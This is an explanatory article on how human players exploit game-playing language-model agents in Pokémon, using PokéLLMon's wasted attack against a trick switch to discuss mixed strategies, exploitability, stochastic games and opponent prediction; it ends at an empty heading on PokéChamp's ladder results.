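# How human players mislead game-playing AI agents: trick switches, short-sighted choices and opponent modelling

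## The battle game and the trick that fooled a language model

A trick switch is a tactic in the battle game Pokémon. A player sends out a creature that invites a particular attack, then replaces it with one that the attack cannot hurt. The opponent has already committed to the attack and wastes the turn.

*PokéLLMon* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024) describes a program of the same name that connects GPT-4 to Pokémon Showdown, a public battle site, where it won about half of its games against people. In one game in January 2024, an experienced opponent sent out Kyurem, a Pokémon weak to dragon-type attacks, and on the next turn swapped it for Tapu Bulu, which is immune to them. The program had just used its only enhanced attack on a dragon-type move, which did no damage.

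Researchers call such a program an agent. It receives a description of the game and returns an action. An agent could fall for the trick because it keeps no record of past play, because it keeps a record but doesn't try to predict what the opponent will do next, or because it looks too few turns ahead. It could also always give the same reply to the same situation, so that anyone who knows the reply can plan around it. These faults need different remedies, and one wasted attack rarely shows which of them caused it.

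### The rules behind the trick

In the one-against-one format that PokéLLMon played, each side has six Pokémon, one on the field and five in reserve. The Pokémon on the field usually has four moves. On each turn, a player either uses one of those moves or switches to a reserve, so there are at most nine possible actions. A Pokémon whose hit points reach zero faints and is out of the battle, and a player loses when all six have fainted.

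Both players choose their actions at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, and the game carries out the actions only once it has both (Sarantinos, 2022, *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty*). The trick depends on the rule that, with rare exceptions, switches come before attacks. An attack therefore lands on whichever Pokémon is on the field after the switch, even if the player chose that attack with another target in mind.

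An attack's damage depends heavily on types, of which there are 18 (fire, water, dragon, fairy and so on). Every attack has one type and every Pokémon has one or two. The game multiplies the damage by 2, 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the attack's type and the target's. A fire attack such as Charizard's "Fire Blast" does double damage to a grass-type like Venusaur. If the target has two types, the game multiplies the two factors together, so a zero for either type means the attack does no damage. Of the 324 pairings that Hu and colleagues list, 51 double the damage, 61 halve it and only 8 reduce it to nothing. Dragon against fairy is one of the eight, so dragon attacks do no damage to Tapu Bulu, which is part fairy.

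A switch that is voluntary rather than forced uses up the player's action for the turn, and the incoming Pokémon may take a hit that it cannot return. Sarantinos therefore advises switching only when the expected attack will do little damage or when the opponent is likely to switch too. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) finds the same trade-off in the official format, where each side has two Pokémon on the field and a switch may dodge a predicted hit but "invites a punish".

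When a Pokémon faints, its player must switch in a replacement, but this forced switch does not use up an action. According to *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024), the opponent does not act again until the replacement is in. The player who switched then gets a full turn and can attack or, as Hu and colleagues note, switch again.

Players also hide information from each other. In the Random Battles format, the site deals each player a random team, and a player learns an opposing Pokémon's species only when it first comes onto the field. The player learns its moves, ability and held item later, if at all. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that players exploit this by revealing details that suggest one kind of team and then surprising the opponent with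 another. The paper describes accurate prediction of the opponent's choices as the key skill that separates high-level players from the rest. It gives the example of a move that could win the battle but is safe only if the opponent is about to switch Pokémon.

### How PokéLLMon chooses an action

GPT-4 had no special training for these battles. Hu and colleagues built software that writes a text (the prompt) before every turn, passes it to the model and sends the model's answer to the battle site.

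To describe the battle in text, the software reads the server's messages, updates its own copy of the game, and writes out the agent's team, the known part of the opponent's team, field conditions such as weather, and a log of both sides' actions in earlier turns. Given only this description, GPT-4 won 26 of 100 battles against a bot that follows hand-written rules. Human players in the site's public ranked queue won about 60 percent against the same bot.

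A log of actions does not necessarily show whether they worked. In one early battle, the agent kept using "Crabhammer", a water attack, on a Toxicroak whose ability cancels water damage. A human watching the screen would have seen the word "Immune", but the agent's prompt did not contain it, and the opponent used those turns to triple Toxicroak's attack strength. Hu and colleagues therefore added text feedback on how far hit points had changed, whether an attack had been effective, which side had moved first, and what other effects the moves had. They call this in-context reinforcement learning, although it involves no training in the usual sense, since only the prompt changes and the model's weights stay the same. The win rate rose ten points to 36 percent, but with 100 battles per setting, this is only suggestive evidence of an improvement.

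Feedback of this kind arrives one turn late, so the software also tries to prevent some of the mistakes by looking up facts and adding them to the prompt. These facts list which types each Pokémon is strong or weak against and describe the effects of moves and abilities. GPT-4 did not reliably know the type matchups. When Hu and colleagues asked it to classify all 324 type pairings, their table shows 262 correct answers, or 81 percent (their text gives 84). Adding the type facts raised the win rate from 36 to 55 percent, and adding the move and ability facts as well brought it to 58.

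Finally, the model independently generates three actions, and the agent plays the most common one. Hu and colleagues introduced this vote because the agent tended to switch Pokémon turn after turn without attacking when it faced a strong opponent. With the vote, the win rate rose from 58 to 64 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size.

Nothing in these steps, as Hu and colleagues describe them, asks the model what the opponent is about to do.

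### Zygarde's wasted attack

The episode begins with the agent's Zygarde on the field, with one chance to use what Hu and colleagues call an enhanced attack move. They do not name the enhancement. Dynamax, the obvious candidate in this generation of the game, fits badly because it raises a Pokémon's hit points and gives it stronger moves for three turns, not for a single use. *Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), whose agent extends PokéLLMon, also reports disabling Dynamax partly to stay consistent with the earlier work.

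At the end of turn 2, the human's Mawile faints. The human must replace it and picks Kyurem, which takes double damage from dragon attacks. In turn 3, both sides choose at the same time. The agent sees Kyurem and selects a dragon move with the enhancement, while the human chooses to switch to Tapu Bulu. The switch resolves first, so the dragon attack hits Tapu Bulu and does no damage.

The human gave up little to carry out this trick. Losing Mawile hurt, but there is no sign that the player sacrificed it on purpose, so the loss hardly counts as part of the trick. Bringing in Kyurem used no action and exposed it to no attack, because the agent could not move until Kyurem was in place. It may have given away some information, if the agent had not yet seen that Kyurem was on the team. Switching to Tapu Bulu was a bigger sacrifice because it used the human's action for turn 3, so the human could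 not attack Zygarde that turn. It was also risky. If the agent had picked an attack of a type that hurts Tapu Bulu, Tapu Bulu would have taken the enhanced hit and been unable to strike back until the next turn.

The agent lost its turn too, so neither side gained an action. The human gained an advantage because the agent had lost its enhancement and could not get it back, while the human had an undamaged Tapu Bulu facing Zygarde and an undamaged Kyurem in reserve.

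The human could have sent in Tapu Bulu right after Mawile fainted. That forced switch would not have used an action, so the human would still have had one for turn 3. But the agent would then have seen the immunity before choosing, and could have put the enhancement on another move or saved it. The human instead sent in Kyurem first and switched to Tapu Bulu on turn 3, which used up that action but let the human control what the agent saw when it decided.

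Two parts of PokéLLMon's design probably made this easier. The retrieved type facts are meant to steer the agent towards attacks that do double damage, and with Kyurem on the field they favoured a dragon move. Any experienced player knows the same facts and could work out the same recommendation. The vote makes the agent's choices more consistent still. If a single generation picks the dragon move eight times in ten, at least two of three generations will pick it about nine times in ten (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896). Both features help against an opponent who is not trying to guess the next action, but they make the agent easier to exploit for a human who is, because that player can choose a counter in advance.

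It is less certain that the human planned all of this. Hu and colleagues call the move a trick that lured the agent, and their project page, *PokéLLMon*, attributes the misdirection to an experienced player, but neither account quotes the player. The player might instead have brought in Kyurem to attack, noticed the danger from Zygarde and retreated. The agent's loss is the same either way, but only a planned switch would show that the player had read the agent's habits. Hu and colleagues present a single example and do not count how often opponents managed anything similar.

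### Remembering past turns and predicting the next one

Hu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the agent deciding "only based on the current state information", while experienced players also predict the opponent's next action. They expect that an agent will need training in real battles before it can see through tricks, and leave that training to future work.

Taken literally, the first half of this diagnosis does not fit their own design, because the agent did have a history. The prompt contained a log of earlier turns, with both sides' actions and, by the time of the online games, text feedback on the results. The design lacks a step that uses this history, or anything else, to predict the opponent's next action.

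Grigsby and colleagues write that players teach the game on the idea that one's own policy (the rule for choosing actions) should depend on estimates of the opponent's policy and team. The record of the battle so far is the evidence for both estimates. An agent can have that whole record, never form the estimates, and still be surprised by the opponent's next move.

Later experiments suggest that the log of past turns does affect play. Zhuo and colleagues rebuilt PokéLLMon-type players on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied how many past turns the prompt could include. Over 500 battles, players that saw up to ten past turns beat players that saw five, by a margin unlikely to be chance (an adjusted p-value of about 0.025). No other window lengths compared for these players differed significantly. The result does not show that the model uses the log to predict anything. A longer window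 preserves more of the opponent's revealed moves and more reports of failed attacks, and either could help a player win without predicting the opponent's next action.

In any case, memory could not have helped much on turn 3. Only two turns had passed by Hu and colleagues' numbering, too few to learn much about a stranger's habits, and the log covered the current battle, not earlier games against the same person. However, a Pokémon weak to dragon attacks had just come in, with no loss to its player, against an opponent with an enhanced attack ready. A good player could suspect a switch from that alone by asking what they would do in the opponent's place. The current state was therefore enough to support a prediction, which makes the contrast that Hu and colleagues draw less clear.

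The agent could not have known that Tapu Bulu was on the team unless the human had shown it earlier in the battle. It might have guessed that a switch was coming without knowing what it would then be attacking. In that case, it would have been sensible to save the enhancement or put it on a move that few likely replacements resist. The dragon attack may also have been a reasonable bet, because many players would have left Kyurem in, and the attack would have done double damage. One failure does not prove that the choice was wrong. That depends on how often opponents switch in that position and how easily they can foresee the agent's choice and punish it.

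Looking further ahead would not have been enough, because the false assumption was about the current turn. A program could examine the next ten turns and still open with the dragon move if it assumed that Kyurem would stay on the field. An agent can look many turns ahead and still be short-sighted if it ignores what its opponent may do now.

*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) describes a later agent that predicts the opponent's actions in a separate step. It prompts the language model for a few promising actions for the agent, and separately for the opponent's most likely actions. It then compares the combinations and plays the action whose worst possible outcome is best. In the Kyurem position, such an agent would have explicitly considered a switch by the opponent, but only if the model had listed it as a likely action.

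PokéLLMon has no such step, but GPT-4 may still have made a prediction. A model can take a likely switch into account without being asked to, and an agent that considered a switch and judged it unlikely could also have wasted the attack. Two experiments would help separate these cases. The first would replay the same positions with the log removed to see whether the choices change. The second would ask the model before each choice what the opponent will do, then compare its answer with the opponent's actual move and with the model's own action. The model might forecast the switch correctly and still play the dragon move.

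## Why a predictable choice loses when both players choose at once

Whether PokéLLMon was wrong to use the dragon move depends on how likely the human was to switch and on what the agent's other moves would have done. Hu and colleagues report neither, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent is choosing between two attacks. Its dragon move does 100 points of damage if the human's Pokémon stays and none if the human switches to an immune one. A more general move does 50 points if the Pokémon stays and 60 if the human switches.

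| Damage done by the agent (illustrative) | Human stays | Human switches |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon move | 100 | 0 |
| General move | 50 | 60 |

The agent wants the number to be high and the human wants it to be low. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

### Best responses and mixed strategies

A best response is the action that does best against a given choice by the opponent. The agent's best response is the dragon move if the human stays and the general move if the human switches. The human's best response is to switch against the dragon move and stay against the general move. So for any pair of actions in the table, one side would do better by changing its action.

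An agent that assumes the Pokémon in front of it will stay always picks the dragon move. It does no damage to a human who knows this and always switches. Researchers build such agents, mostly as test opponents. Grunt, one that Grigsby and colleagues use, picks the attack that would do the most damage to the Pokémon now on the field.

If the agent has to commit to one action, the general move is safer because it never does less than 50 points, and PokéChamp's rule of playing the action with the best worst case would choose it here. The agent can do slightly better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If it plays the dragon move with probability p, its average damage is:

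- 100p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 50p if the human stays
- 60(1 − p) = 60 − 60p if the human switches

A higher p raises the agent's average score in one case and lowers it in the other, so its worst-case average is highest when the two are equal, at p = 1/11. The agent then averages 54.5 points whatever the human does.

The human can do the same calculation. If the human switches with probability q, the dragon move averages 100(1 − q) and the general move averages 50 + 10q. These are equal at q = 5/11, and the agent then averages 54.5 with either move. The two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, so neither player gains by changing alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a game like this one has such a pair. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* gives a general statement of the theorem.

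The agent can also use the 5/11 figure to choose its move. If the chance of a switch is below 5/11, or about 45 percent, the dragon move does more damage on average, and above that the general move does. At 20 percent, for example, the dragon move averages 80 points and the general move 52. The agent only needs to estimate whether the chance of a switch is above or below 5/11.

The table leaves out the human's own attack, which the human gives up by switching. Suppose that attack would do 30 points of damage to the agent's side. Subtracting 30 from both entries in the "stays" column doesn't change the agent's threshold, because both of its moves lose the same amount. But the human now has more reason to stay, so an agent at equilibrium should play the dragon move four times in eleven instead of once in eleven. In a real battle, the agent would have to work out numbers like these for every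 position, with up to nine actions on each side.

### Measuring how exposed a policy is

A fixed choice loses a lot only when the opponent has a strong response to it. Exploitability measures how much a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, when the opponent plays the best response to it. In the original table, always playing the dragon move has an exploitability of 54.5, because the human can reduce the damage to zero. Always playing the general move is just as predictable, but its exploitability is only 4.5.

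Randomising helps only if the proportions are about right. An agent that tosses a coin between the two moves averages 30 points against a human who always switches, which is much worse than playing the general move every time. PokéLLMon's vote among three generated actions also changes the proportions. If the model picked the dragon move once in eleven generations, as it should at equilibrium, the vote would reduce this to about once in 43 turns, and the damage the agent could guarantee would fall from 54.5 to 51.2.

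A full battle is too large for anyone to compute the exact best response, so researchers estimate exploitability by building an opponent to exploit the agent. Yu built one for PokaiTrainer, which computes a mixed strategy for each turn using counterfactual regret minimisation. This method plays the turn against itself many times, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better, and averages the results. Yu's opponent could see the resulting strategy and which Pokémon the agent really had, but not the action the agent then drew at random. Yu also tested decoupled UCT, a search method that keeps separate scores for each side's actions and may never reach an equilibrium.

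| How the agent picks from its strategy | Informed opponent's wins, equilibrium method | Informed opponent's wins, decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top action | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| A mix tilted towards the top action | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| The mix as computed | 49.6% | 83.6% |

Each figure comes from 256 games, so it could be off by about six points. The agent using the equilibrium method has the same network and search in all three rows. The informed opponent's advantage disappears once the agent randomises properly. Decoupled UCT randomises in the wrong proportions, spreading its choices so widely that it often plays actions a good opponent can punish.

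Ordinary matches did not show this difference. The two methods were about even over 2,048 games against each other. Against a simple rule-based searcher, decoupled UCT won 85.5 percent of games and the equilibrium method won 78.5 percent. A developer who looked only at these results could easily choose decoupled UCT, the more exploitable agent.

Another way to estimate exploitability is to freeze an agent and train a second one to beat it. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did this with four agents that had learned by imitating human games and then playing against versions of themselves. After three million training steps, the second agent won nearly every game against each of the four. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did the same with Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponent earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about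 0.25 against later ones, so self-play had reduced the weakness without removing it. These estimates are minimums, because a better-trained opponent might find more to exploit.

### Steering the agent into a known reply

In a trick switch, the human sets up a position in which they know how the agent will reply, then plays the best response to that reply.

In the example, the human could instead send in Tapu Bulu immediately. Suppose Tapu Bulu then takes 60 points of damage from the general move and does 30 in return, which leaves the agent 30 points ahead. That is better for the human than sending in Kyurem against an agent at equilibrium, which would leave the agent 38.2 points ahead on average once the table includes the human's attack.

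If the agent is certain to play the dragon move, the human can send in Kyurem and then switch, and neither side does any damage. This is 30 points better for the human than sending in Tapu Bulu directly. If the agent plays the dragon move with probability p, the human loses 60(1 − p) points on average by planning to switch, so the trick is worth using only when p is above one half. A player might therefore avoid it against an expert and use it against a program, although this calculation ignores later turns.

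### Whether choosing from the present state is a flaw

Hu and colleagues blame the wasted attack on an agent that decides from the current state alone, but in game theory deciding that way is not necessarily a weakness. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied games that move from state to state. In each state, both players choose at the same time, and their choices determine how much one pays the other and how likely the game is to stop or move to another state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the first general model of a game that unfolds over time.

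A policy is stationary if it depends only on the present state. Shapley proved that both players in a zero-sum game of this kind have an optimal stationary policy if they can see the state and randomise their choices, and if every step has some chance of ending the game.

*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) restates the proof. If the players already knew what every state was worth, they could treat each state as a single table like the one above, where each entry is the immediate payoff plus the average worth of whatever comes next. Solving the table would give them the right mixed strategy for that state.

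They don't know these values at the start, but they can guess them, solve all the tables, use the answers as new guesses, and repeat. If every step has a probability of at least s of ending the game, each round multiplies the largest gap between two sets of guesses by at most 1 − s. With s = 0.1, a gap of 100 points falls to at most about 12 after 20 rounds. All starting guesses therefore lead to the same final values. The mixed strategies that solve the final tables are optimal, and those tables don't depend on the past.

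A Pokémon battle doesn't quite fit these conditions, because a player can't normally knock out six Pokémon in one turn. But if battles have a maximum length, the same conclusion follows from working backwards from the last possible turn, as long as the state includes the turn number. The result can fail in endless games judged by long-run average payoff. Vrieze explains in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* that players in those games may need policies that depend on history.

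The agent must be able to randomise. In the example, an agent with no memory has no weakness to exploit if it plays the dragon move at random one time in eleven. An opponent can still hold an agent to zero if it always picks the dragon move, even when it remembers every game it has played. Vrieze also cites a result that the best response to a stationary policy can itself be stationary, so a human who already knows how such an agent replies doesn't need to remember anything either.

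### What history adds when teams are hidden

Shapley's result assumes that both players can see the state, and in Pokémon they can't. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the human has an immune Pokémon in reserve, and the human always switches to it if they have one and otherwise stays. The dragon move then averages 60 points and the general move averages 54 (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50). An agent that plays perfectly will therefore choose the dragon move, even though the human will make it fail four times in ten.

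If the human had shown Tapu Bulu three turns earlier, the same Pokémon would be on the field, but the agent should play differently. It would know that the human has a Pokémon immune to dragon moves. If it always played the dragon move, the human could switch to Tapu Bulu and take no damage. The history matters here because the agent can learn from it something about the present state that it can't see.

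The human's actions can also be evidence of whether they have an immune Pokémon in reserve. Suppose players with one would send Kyurem into this danger 60 percent of the time, and players without one 20 percent of the time. After seeing Kyurem come in, the agent should raise its estimate that the human has one from 40 percent to 67 percent (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12)). At 67 percent, the dragon move is a mistake if the human always switches when able to.

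Yu's agent does this kind of calculation with a public belief state, which combines everything both players can see with probabilities for what they can't. In the official format, each player secretly picks four of six Pokémon, so there are 15 possible selections at the start and at most six once the first two are on the field. After each action, the agent raises the probability of the selections that would have made that action likely, but it limits how far one surprising action can lower the probability of the others.

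The phrase "current state" can therefore mislead. In the formal description by Karten and colleagues, the state of a battle includes its history so far, so an agent that used the whole state would already be using the past. If the phrase means only the Pokémon on the field, an agent that used the current state would be much more limited.

An opponent's past moves are also useful when the opponent plays badly. The equilibrium strategy averages 54.5 points against a human who never switches, the same as against an expert. An agent that detected this habit could play the dragon move every time and average 100. But the agent would then be predictable too, and a human could stay in for several turns to encourage it to keep playing the dragon move, then switch.

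### Telling the four explanations apart

Each of the four explanations for a wasted attack predicts something different, and an experiment could check for it.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of past play | The agent chooses in the same way on the same board, whatever happened earlier. It falls for a repeated trick as often the tenth time as the first. | A record of earlier turns or games, but only after the first attempt |
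| No prediction of the opponent's action | The agent ignores signs that a switch is coming, including signs on the board. | A forecast of what the opponent will do |
| Shallow lookahead | The agent makes mistakes whose cost comes later than the last turn it examines. | A deeper search |
| Fixed reply | The agent gives the same answer every time it sees the same position and history. | Random choice in the right proportions |

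An experimenter could take a position where a switch is possible and give the agent two versions that differ only in the log. In one, the human has stayed in against every earlier threat, and in the other the human has always switched. If the agent chooses the same move in both, it isn't using the log to predict. The experimenter could then tell the agent that a switch is 80 percent likely. If the agent changed to the general move, that would suggest it had lacked a forecast. If it still played the dragon move, the problem would be in how it turns a forecast into a choice.

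The effect of lookahead is harder to isolate. In the basic table, the harm from the dragon move comes on the same turn, so a one-turn search can find it if the search includes a possible switch. A deeper search that assumes the human will stay may score the dragon move even higher, because it also counts the later benefits of a hit that never lands.

Looking ahead does matter for the enhancement that PokéLLMon wasted. Suppose the agent could gain 30 points by saving it for later. The dragon move is then worth 70 if the human stays and −30 if the human switches, and the threshold falls from 5/11 to 2/11. At a 30 percent chance of a switch, an agent that looks only at the current turn would use the dragon move, while one that also counted the value of saving the enhancement would not. To choose correctly, an agent needs both the deeper search and a reasonable forecast of whether the human will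 switch.

A fixed reply can make an agent lose even when it has none of the other three faults. Yu's agent keeps track of what it has seen, considers the opponent's possible actions and searches several turns ahead, but the informed opponent still won 77.7 percent of games when the agent always played its top action. An experimenter testing a language model for a fixed reply would have to give it the same prompt many times and count the answers, since one battle shows only one of them.

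### Why guessing one step further does not solve it

The obvious fix is to have the agent consider what the human expects it to do. Economists model this thinking as level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that the other reasons exactly one step less than they do. The model starts with a level-0 player who follows a simple rule, such as leaving Kyurem on the field.

A level-1 agent expects the human to stay, so it plays the dragon move. A level-2 human expects the dragon move and switches. A level-3 agent expects the switch and plays the general move, and a level-4 human expects the general move and stays. A level-5 agent expects the human to stay, so it plays the dragon move again. PokéLLMon's choice looks like level 1, although this doesn't prove that the model reasoned that way.

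Moving the agent from level 1 to level 3 would defeat this trick. The agent would do 60 points of damage to a human who switches. Against a human who stays, it would do only 50, when the dragon move would have done 100. This new weakness is small here because the general move is fairly safe, but it could be as bad as the old one in a game where every action had a strong counter. Moving up another two levels would fully restore the original weakness.

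A higher level isn't always better, either. If 70 percent of opponents stay and 30 percent switch, the dragon move averages 70 points and the general move 53, so the level-1 agent does better. The agent gains most by being exactly one step ahead of the person it is playing, which requires evidence about that person. Without such evidence, the equilibrium strategy is the safe choice because the human can't beat it by guessing further.

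Angliss and colleagues found a circular pattern of this sort among trained agents. Their training methods included fictitious play, in which an agent practises against its own earlier versions, and double oracle, which chooses practice opponents by solving for an equilibrium among them. When all the agents used a single team, the fictitious-play agent won 83 of 100 games against a version that had first learned from human games. That version won 83 of 100 against the double-oracle agent, which won 62 of 100 against the original fictitious-play agent. The results show that beating one strong opponent doesn't guarantee beating the next, although these agents were not necessarily reasoning in levels. The pattern weakened as the researchers added more teams.

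### How often opponents exploit a weakness

Exploitability measures how much a policy loses to the opponent that best counters it. It doesn't measure how often a real agent meets a position like the one with Kyurem, or how many people know the agent's habits and try to exploit them. In the single-team tests by Angliss and colleagues, a bot that always picked its most powerful attack won 48 of 100 games against the fictitious-play agent. The bot was about as predictable as a player can be, but the fictitious-play agent had not learned to exploit that.

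The evidence from human opponents is mixed. Yu looked at best-of-three matches on the public ladder, where a player who was learning to exploit the agent should have done better in later games. The agent won 53.4 percent of first games, 50.5 percent of second games and 61.8 percent of third games, so there was no sign of such learning. But the agent chose at random from a mix that even the informed opponent could barely exploit, and three games may be too few for a person to find a pattern. The three percentages also cover different sets of opponents, because players reached a third game only if they had split the first two. Angliss and colleagues report that strong players did learn to beat their best agent after enough games in a row, but don't say how many games it took.

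## What recorded battles show about language-model agents

Hu and colleagues entered PokéLLMon in the site's public ranked queue, known as the ladder, on 25 and 26 January 2024, where it won just under half of 105 battles against strangers. It also won 28 of 50 battles against one invited player with more than 15 years' experience of the games, whom they describe as having average ability.

| Opponents | Battles | Agent's wins | Win rate | Plausible range |
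|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder players | 105 | 51 | 48.57% | 39–58% |
| Invited player | 50 | 28 | 56.00% | 42–69% |
| Ladder players using attrition | 16 | 3 | 18.75% | 7–43% |
| Other ladder players | 89 | 48 | 53.93% | 44–64% |

The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each long-run win rate. The intervals are wide because the samples are small, and the first two include 50 percent. The result against the invited player also depends on one person's strengths and weaknesses. That player faced the same agent 50 times, so the battles could have shown signs of learning, but Hu and colleagues report only the total.

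A win rate near 50 percent on the ladder is weak evidence of skill. The site tends to pair players with similar ratings, so players meet stronger opponents as they win and weaker ones as they lose. Grigsby and colleagues point out that in popular modern formats almost everyone should win about half of their games, unless they play well below human level. They add that the PokéLLMon results omit the two ratings that correct for this: Glicko-1, which uses a player's full record, and GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly drawn player.

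Bots that follow hand-written rules also win close to 50 percent of their battles. The bot Hu and colleagues used as a test opponent won about 40 percent of 254 ladder battles. Grigsby and colleagues ran a rule-based bot from the same software library, and it won 28 of 60 battles in the latest random-team format. PokéLLMon's 51 wins in 105 battles are not clearly better than either result. The bot Grigsby and colleagues ran won only 16 of 75 battles in a first-generation format where people build their own teams and battles last longer. That record probably overstates its skill, because its low rating matched it with the weakest opponents.

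Some of those opponents correctly wrote in the chat that they were playing a bot. Grigsby and colleagues attribute this to the bot's narrow choice of moves and its lack of any plan lasting several turns. People can evidently notice that an opponent is predictable without being told.

### Attrition

PokéLLMon did worst against people who played for attrition, using a Pokémon with high defence and a healing move to wear the other team down slowly. The move "Recover" restores 50 percent of a Pokémon's hit points. If the agent's best attack removes 30 percent each turn, the human can cancel all the damage by healing on three turns out of five (5 × 30 = 3 × 50). The human can use the other two turns to attack or to raise the Pokémon's defence further.

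The agent has to strengthen its attack before it can break through. If it spends one turn doubling its attack strength, the same attack removes 60 percent per turn, more than Recover restores. But the doubling move does no damage itself, so an agent that compares actions by their immediate effect will keep attacking. Hu and colleagues explain the losses this way and say that the agent does not carry a long-term plan from turn to turn.

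Here the agent's mistake was looking too few turns ahead. Unlike in the Kyurem episode, it hardly needed to guess the human's next action, because an opponent who heals whenever necessary is easy to predict. The agent even played this way itself in some battles, poisoning the opposing Pokémon and then repeatedly healing with Recover while the poison drained the opponent's health.

The agent won 3 of 16 battles against attrition and 48 of 89 others, a gap that would arise by chance only about once in 75 samples. The cause is less certain, because Hu and colleagues do not explain how they sorted the battles. Those with attrition lasted 34 turns on average and the others 16. If battles were labelled as attrition only after a defensive Pokémon had survived for a long time, those in which the agent broke through early would have been counted in the other group, and this alone would lower the agent's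 win rate against attrition. The site also assigned teams at random, so people could play for attrition only when they received a suitable Pokémon, and those teams may have been stronger than average.

### The agent's own repeated switching

Switching can also hurt the player who does it. Hu and colleagues compared four ways of getting an action from the model, testing each in 100 battles against the rule-based bot.

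| How the model chose | Actions that were switches | Switches right after another switch | Switches within two turns of another | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 17.05% | 6.21% | 22.98% | 58% |
| Written reasoning first | 26.15% | 10.77% | 34.23% | 54% |
| Best of three options, picked by the model | 19.70% | 5.88% | 23.08% | 60% |
| Vote among three answers | 16.00% | 1.99% | 19.86% | 64% |

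The second row is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes an analysis of the position and then chooses an action. Judging by the length of the battles, the agent made roughly 55 back-to-back switches with this method, compared with about 6 with the vote. In one battle it switched three turns in a row, starting on turn 8. The opponent used those turns to raise its attack to four times the normal level, then quickly defeated the agent's whole team.

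Hu and colleagues call this "panic switching" because the agent's written analyses focus on how dangerous the opposing Pokémon is. A simpler explanation, without panic, is that on each turn the agent sees a strong opponent and a vulnerable Pokémon of its own, and decides to switch. The switch gives the opponent a free turn to get stronger, so switching looks even better on the next turn. Each switch seems reasonable on its own, and the harm is visible only over the whole sequence.

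The vote removed most of the back-to-back switches but did little to reduce a slower pattern, where the agent switches, makes one move and switches again. This pattern made up about 17 percent of switches with a single direct answer and 18 percent with the vote (the fourth column minus the third).

Besides making each choice more consistent, the vote may have made the order of the agent's actions easier to predict, although Hu and colleagues do not test this. With the vote, the agent followed a switch with another switch only about 2 percent of the time, although it switched on 16 percent of turns overall. A human who noticed this could be almost sure that a Pokémon the agent had just brought in would stay and use a move. If that Pokémon had one obvious attack, the human could safely switch to one that resists it. These figures come from games against a bot, so the agent might behave differently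 against people. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to guess the agent's next action with and without the vote.

### How PokéChamp searches

Karten and colleagues presented PokéChamp in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has the forecasting step that PokéLLMon lacks. Like PokéLLMon, it uses a general language model without special training, but it places the model inside a search program that goes through six steps each turn.

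1. It estimates what it cannot see. Statistics from past games suggest which moves, items and strengths the opposing Pokémon probably have, and the model refines some of these estimates from the battle so far.
2. It asks the model for a few promising actions. The prompt includes recent turns and a calculation of how many turns each attack would need to knock out its target. The program adds the best attack according to that calculation and the best switch according to Abyssal, a rule-based bot.
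3. It asks the model to take the opponent's side and list the opponent's likely actions.
4. It plays out the combinations in a copy of the battle software. Where chance matters, as with attacks that can miss, it uses the average result.
5. It repeats this for a limited number of turns, and the model then scores the positions reached. Having more Pokémon left raises the score, for example, and excessive switching lowers it.
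6. For each of its own actions, it finds the lowest score that any listed reply could produce. It plays the action whose lowest score is highest.

An earlier workshop version, *PokeChamp*, combined the model's predictions of the opponent's actions with records of how often people had chosen such actions.

The last step, called minimax, should make the agent cautious. In the invented damage example, if the model lists both staying and switching as possible replies, the worst result is 0 for the dragon move and 50 for the general move, so the program picks the general move. If the model leaves out the switch, the dragon move's worst result rises to 100 while the general move's stays at 50, so the program picks the dragon move and makes the same mistake as PokéLLMon.

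The worst result over part of a list can never be lower than the worst result over the whole list, so omitting a reply can make an action look safer than it is, but never more dangerous. Searching more turns ahead doesn't fix this, because the reply is still missing from every line of play that starts on this turn.

The search also ignores how likely each listed reply is. If the human stays 95 percent of the time, the dragon move averages 95 points and the general move 50.5, but the program still plays the general move to guard against a switch. The forecast affects the choice only by determining which replies are listed. The agent can therefore fail to prepare for a switch the model omits, or play too cautiously because the model lists an unlikely one.

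Karten and colleagues say they look for a single best action, or pure strategy, because the program has little time to compute. The model's lists may vary from one request to the next, which makes the agent less predictable, but nothing keeps that variation near the equilibrium proportions.

### How often the right reply is on the list

Karten and colleagues tested the model's forecasts on recorded games between people. They gave it a position, asked what the opponent would do, and compared its guesses with what the opponent did.

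| Rating of the players | Top guess correct | Correct action among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 16% | 53% |
| 1400 | 16% | 39% |
| 1600 | 13% | 40% |
| 1800 | 15% | 53% |

Random guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time, partly because the model has to name moves the opponent hasn't revealed yet. When the model predicted the actions of the player whose team it could see, its top guess was right 26 to 30 percent of the time.

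Even with five guesses, the model missed the opponent's actual choice in roughly half of the positions. The search may have gone wrong less often than that, because listing one attack prepares the agent fairly well for a similar one and, as Karten and colleagues note, a position may have several good actions. The recordings also show battles as a spectator would see them, so the researchers had to reconstruct hidden details of both teams and may have got some wrong.

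For trick switches, it would be more useful to know how often the list includes a switch when the opponent is about to make one, but Karten and colleagues do not separate switches from attacks. A model that predicts attacks well and switches poorly could produce the percentages in the table, as could a model with the opposite strengths.

### PokéChamp on the ladder

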